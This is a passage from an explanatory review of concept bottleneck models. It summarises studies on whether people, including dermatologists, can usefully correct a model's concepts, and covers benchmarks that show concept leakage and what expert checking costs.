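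The checks below leave the rule until last because changing it can hide the other faults. For example, if a detector mistakes ink for a veil, adding an exception for lesions with regular borders could remove the contradictions, but the new rule would then reflect the detector's mistakes. The numbers come from an invented audit in which 260 lesions are flagged as having a veil and 80 of them are benign.

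1. **Reread the rule with the expert.** Check that the formula matches her meaning, and ask how many exceptions she expects. Suppose she meant only adults, and six of the 80 lesions belong to children. That leaves 74.
2. **Estimate how many contradictions the detector would cause by itself.** Use error rates measured on benign lesions. If the estimate is close to 74, there is no evidence against the rule so far. If it is much lower, something else is wrong as well.
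3. **Get human concept labels.** At least two people should label the 74 lesions, mixed with a random sample of the others, without seeing the scores or the biopsy results. They agree that 50 have no veil, which leaves 24.
4. **Settle the disputed labels.** The annotators disagree about nine of the 24. The expert's definition of a veil excludes four of them, and the photographs of the other five are too unclear to use. That leaves 15.
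5. **Check the outcomes.** A second pathologist reads the slides for these 15 and for some lesions that fit the rule. Two of the 15 turn out to be melanomas, which leaves 13.
6. **Look for a missing concept.** Show the expert the 13 lesions among others, without the biopsy results. She calls eight of them benign and points to the same feature in each. Add that feature to the concept list, and test it on new lesions.
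7. **Revise the rule if necessary.** The last five lesions have a veil, are benign, and look like melanoma to the expert. They are real exceptions, in a set of nearly 200 lesions with a veil. If she expected a few exceptions, the rule can stand. If she expected none, it needs to change, and the revised version needs new cases, because it is easy to write an exception that fits five known lesions.

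## Do people make better decisions and catch more errors with these models?

A dermatologist who uses a model in her clinic can't audit it for every patient, so she has to decide on the spot whether to believe its diagnosis. Concept-based models are supposed to help by letting her see which concepts the model found and correct the wrong ones. Koh and colleagues provided the original evidence in 2020. Correcting just two concepts per knee X-ray brought the error well below that of an ordinary network. Corrections also improved bird identification, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

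A program, not a radiologist or birdwatcher, made these corrections by copying the right values from the datasets' concept labels. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because the bird labels were class-level and because real people make mistakes. They also wrote that showing a benefit for radiologists would take more careful human studies.

Simulated corrections are still common, often under the name "human intervention". They show how a model responds to correct information, but not whether people would supply it. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where a classifier works from a written description of the image, a program added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to the description. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong, but anyone who could choose that concept would already know the correct class. In *Multimodal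 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the score of every concept the dataset marks as present. The simulation in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) covered only misclassified images, and a real user doesn't know which images those are.

### An experiment with 705 people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with people in the UK recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. After exclusions, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others classified sparrows as one of two species. The email task was familiar but used vague concepts, such as "operational tone", while the sparrow task was unfamiliar but used concepts that were easier to see, such as "striped chest".

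Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model used six concepts per task and got eight of the ten items right and two wrong. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support, except for the last 151 recruits for the sparrow task, whom they assigned to even out the groups.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
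| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts that people could switch on and off | 83% | 83% |

Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80%, and the best groups scored about three points higher. All three kinds of support were significantly better than none for emails, but only the two with concepts were for sparrows. The groups with concepts did not differ significantly from the group that saw only the label in either task, so most of the improvement may come from having a second opinion of any kind.

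About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. But people who change concepts may simply be more diligent. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. Their supplementary tables weaken that argument, since the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer on emails from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people, which corresponds to a gain of roughly two percentage points.

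The researchers conclude that these models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in both familiarity and clarity of concepts, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. The conditions for the sparrows were also unusually good, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand.

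### Did people notice the mistakes?

The two items the model got wrong are the most relevant to catching errors. For emails, people who saw the concepts classified 68% of these items correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This is the best evidence in the experiment that concepts help people reject a wrong prediction.

The sparrow results don't confirm this. Unaided people got 73% right overall and 74% right on the photographs that the model classified correctly, so they must have got about 69% right on those it misclassified. By the same calculation, people who saw the model's label got about 55% of the misclassified photographs right, and those who also saw fixed concepts got about 50%. People given adjustable concepts got about 60%, or 65% among those who used them. These differences weren't statistically significant, and rounding could shift the calculated figures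 by about five points. Still, the model seems to have led some people away from correct answers, and showing its concepts didn't prevent that.

People changed 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the rates were 22% and 9%. Because most of a model's concept values are right, even a low rate of unnecessary changes can introduce more errors than people fix. If six of the 60 values a person saw were wrong, then at the sparrow rates the person would change two of the wrong values and 2.7 of the right ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. The changes reduce errors only if more than 13% of the values are wrong for sparrows, or 29% for emails. On the full set of test emails, about 10% of the values were wrong.

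That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The instructions invited them to explore how the prediction would change, so not every click was meant as a correction. The reference concept labels for the emails were also doubtful, because language models had produced them. When two of the researchers labelled the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the concepts for sparrows but only 74% for emails.

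Changing a concept was associated with better decisions only for sparrows. People were right about sparrows in 88% of the cases where they changed a concept and 79% of the cases where they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Wrong concepts can also make people reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows, each additional concept error multiplied the odds that people accepted a correct label by 0.72 if they couldn't change the concepts. If they could, the odds hardly changed (the ratio is 1.12 in the text and 1.21 in the table). The two effects differed significantly from each other, but neither was clearly different from zero. Perhaps people more easily forgive mistakes they can fix.

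Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings to the statement that the system outperforms a novice. The model was wrong in one case out of five, so slightly lower trust may be a good outcome.

### Dermatologists and card players

Doctors may behave differently from lay people sorting sparrows. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a model trained on 22 of the SkinCon concepts to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs and could adjust every concept with a slider. The model's concept accuracy was 91%, not far above the roughly 86% it would get by always predicting "absent". It diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly.

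Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes in about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis. Roughly half of the changes looked like corrections, where a doctor moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The rest were intermediate values or repeated adjustments, which suggests that the doctors were uncertain or trying things out.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model often misread cards because its training images had shown aces and sevens in a different style. About 65% of all the changes people made were to this version, so they did respond to its mistakes. Concept-based explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Changing concepts often increased people's trust,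 sometimes in a model that didn't deserve it.

Agreement with the model is a poor measure of error detection, because a dermatologist who agreed with it on all ten photographs would have misdiagnosed three. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study can't show whether the 12 experts would have done better or worse without the model and its sliders, since all of them had both. The Blackjack groups had only 13 people each, too few to detect a modest improvement.

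Neither team planted a mistake in the label predictor to see whether anyone would find it. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to such a test. People looked at images and predictions from a model whose learned associations no longer held, and chose which concepts to remove. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than automatic methods. This suggests that people can recognise a concept that shouldn't count. Noticing that a veil should count twice as much as irregular streaks is harder, because both concepts belong in the rule.

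### Robots with a known rule

With real patients, nobody knows the true rule, so it is hard to tell why a correction failed to help. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues avoid this problem by generating artificial data. One of their benchmarks consists of pictures of 7,680 robots, each belonging to one of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The robots vary in nine body parts, and feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The main labelling rule adds up points:

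score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

P(Glorp) = σ(4.2 × score)

Each body part counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model's list of concepts includes everything in this rule except the elbows. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body and a round head, but none of the other features, scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also has elbows, its score is −0.5, and there is an 89% probability that it is a Drent. The seven listed concepts are identical in both cases, so correcting them doesn't help distinguish the two robots. A model given every feature could reach 99% accuracy, but the best possible accuracy without elbows, calculated from the rule, is about 93%.

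The feet create another gap, because the training images show only six of the ten foot shapes. Annotators who described what they saw would list those six as separate concepts and miss the general distinction between pointy and flat. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes. All their foot concepts are correctly "absent", so the model has no concept from which to determine whether to add eight points.

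The table shows an ordinary CBM's accuracy when a program simulating an expert corrects the concepts most likely to change the prediction. The simulated expert is right about each concept 80% of the time. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

| Concepts | No corrections | Up to one, always right | Up to one, simulated expert | All, always right | All, simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
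| The seven from the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| With six separate foot shapes | 77.6% | 83.5% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 80.5% |

The simulated expert did better with one correction than with all of them, because each further answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. At best, the CBM with this expert's help only matched the ordinary network, which needs no expert. Real experts can also say they are unsure, which the simulated expert never did.

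### Faults in the data and faults in the model

Skirzyński and colleagues trace the failure in the table's second row to the data. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM gave the right label to 92% of the robots with familiar feet but to only 77% of the others. Three other designs pass extra image information to the label predictor, so they could in principle have made up for the missing concept. All three failed to beat the ordinary network, each for a different reason.

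The CEM encoded whether unfamiliar feet were pointy, and a probe could recover this with 99% accuracy. But the CEM's label predictor had learned from familiar feet and made little use of the information. In ECBM, learning the incomplete concepts damaged the image encoding, and accuracy rose by eight points when the researchers trained without these concepts. In ProbCBM, a correction replaces the image-based vector for a concept with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". These two vectors were almost the same for concepts that the model couldn't detect, so correcting those concepts had little effect.

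To confirm that the last fault lies in the architecture, Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler rule that depends only on mouth, feet and knees, all of which were on the concept list. Under this rule, 87.5% of the robots are Glorps. One perfect correction per robot raised the ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, but ProbCBM stayed at 87.5% because it still classified every robot as a Glorp. A clinic using such a model would see good average accuracy, but its doctors would have no effective way to correct the model on rare cases.

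The benchmark also shows that comparing models only before their concepts are corrected can lead someone to keep a wrong expert rule. Knees are evidence against the label Glorp, but the researchers forced their weight to be zero or higher, as an expert with a mistaken belief might. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because the detector could only guess about knees and the constraint made the model ignore those guesses. Once all the concepts were corrected, the constraint hurt accuracy, which rose by only one or two points with it and by about eight without it.

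A language model that corrected the concepts was right about 80% of the time, the same as the simulated expert, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert recovered 42%. The language model could only guess about knees, which needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the results switched too. It is therefore worth measuring a person's accuracy on the concepts that the concept-based model gets wrong before relying on their corrections.

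### When a correct correction makes things worse

Corrections can also fail because of how the model learned its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared CBMs trained on human concept labels with CBMs trained on labels from CLIP, using two real datasets. In every case, a program made the corrections using the human labels.

| Dataset | Source of training labels | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
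|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| CUB, 25 species | Online workers | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The two skin models look equally good until someone corrects a concept. On the birds, the CLIP-trained model loses almost half its accuracy when every concept is correct, although it otherwise looks far better than the other model. The bird results come from a single run, but the robot results showed the same pattern.

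Leakage explains much of the loss. On the robots, the researchers "corrected" the CLIP-trained model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell nearly as much as with the true answers, even though no answer had changed. The label predictor had been relying on the exact scores, which any correction erased. A dermatologist who correctly pointed out a veil to such a model could make its diagnosis worse, and the same can happen if the model's veil score was never based on the veil.

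### What the checking costs

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the cost of checking with a second benchmark, in which a model decides whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit once. The model labels the boards it is sure about, subject to a target of 99% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a person, who can check individual concepts instead of the whole board. The benefit is

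work saved = share of boards labelled by the model − average share of concepts that a person checks

With clear images, the CBM labelled 79.8% of the boards without help, while an ordinary network labelled 2.6% at the same target. Letting a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the CBM's share to 84.0% and the work saved to 81.9%. Letting them check as many as necessary raised its share to 88.5%, but the extra checking reduced the work saved to 74.5%. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The ordinary CBM also remained unsure about many invalid boards that broke only a few constraints, even with every concept confirmed.

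For the skin lesions, checking at most one concept per lesion raised accuracy by 3.5 points with the clinicians' labels. For 1,000 lesions, that is up to 1,000 expert judgments for 35 more correct diagnoses, or up to about 29 judgments for each. Checking up to five concepts per lesion brought accuracy to 83.8% and required up to 34 judgments for each additional correct diagnosis. These estimates assume that the dermatologist's answers always match the dataset and that a program chooses which concepts she checks.

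That extra work may be reasonable if she checks a few concepts in doubtful cases. But if she has to check all seven criteria on every lesion, she has already completed the checklist and could add up the points without the model.
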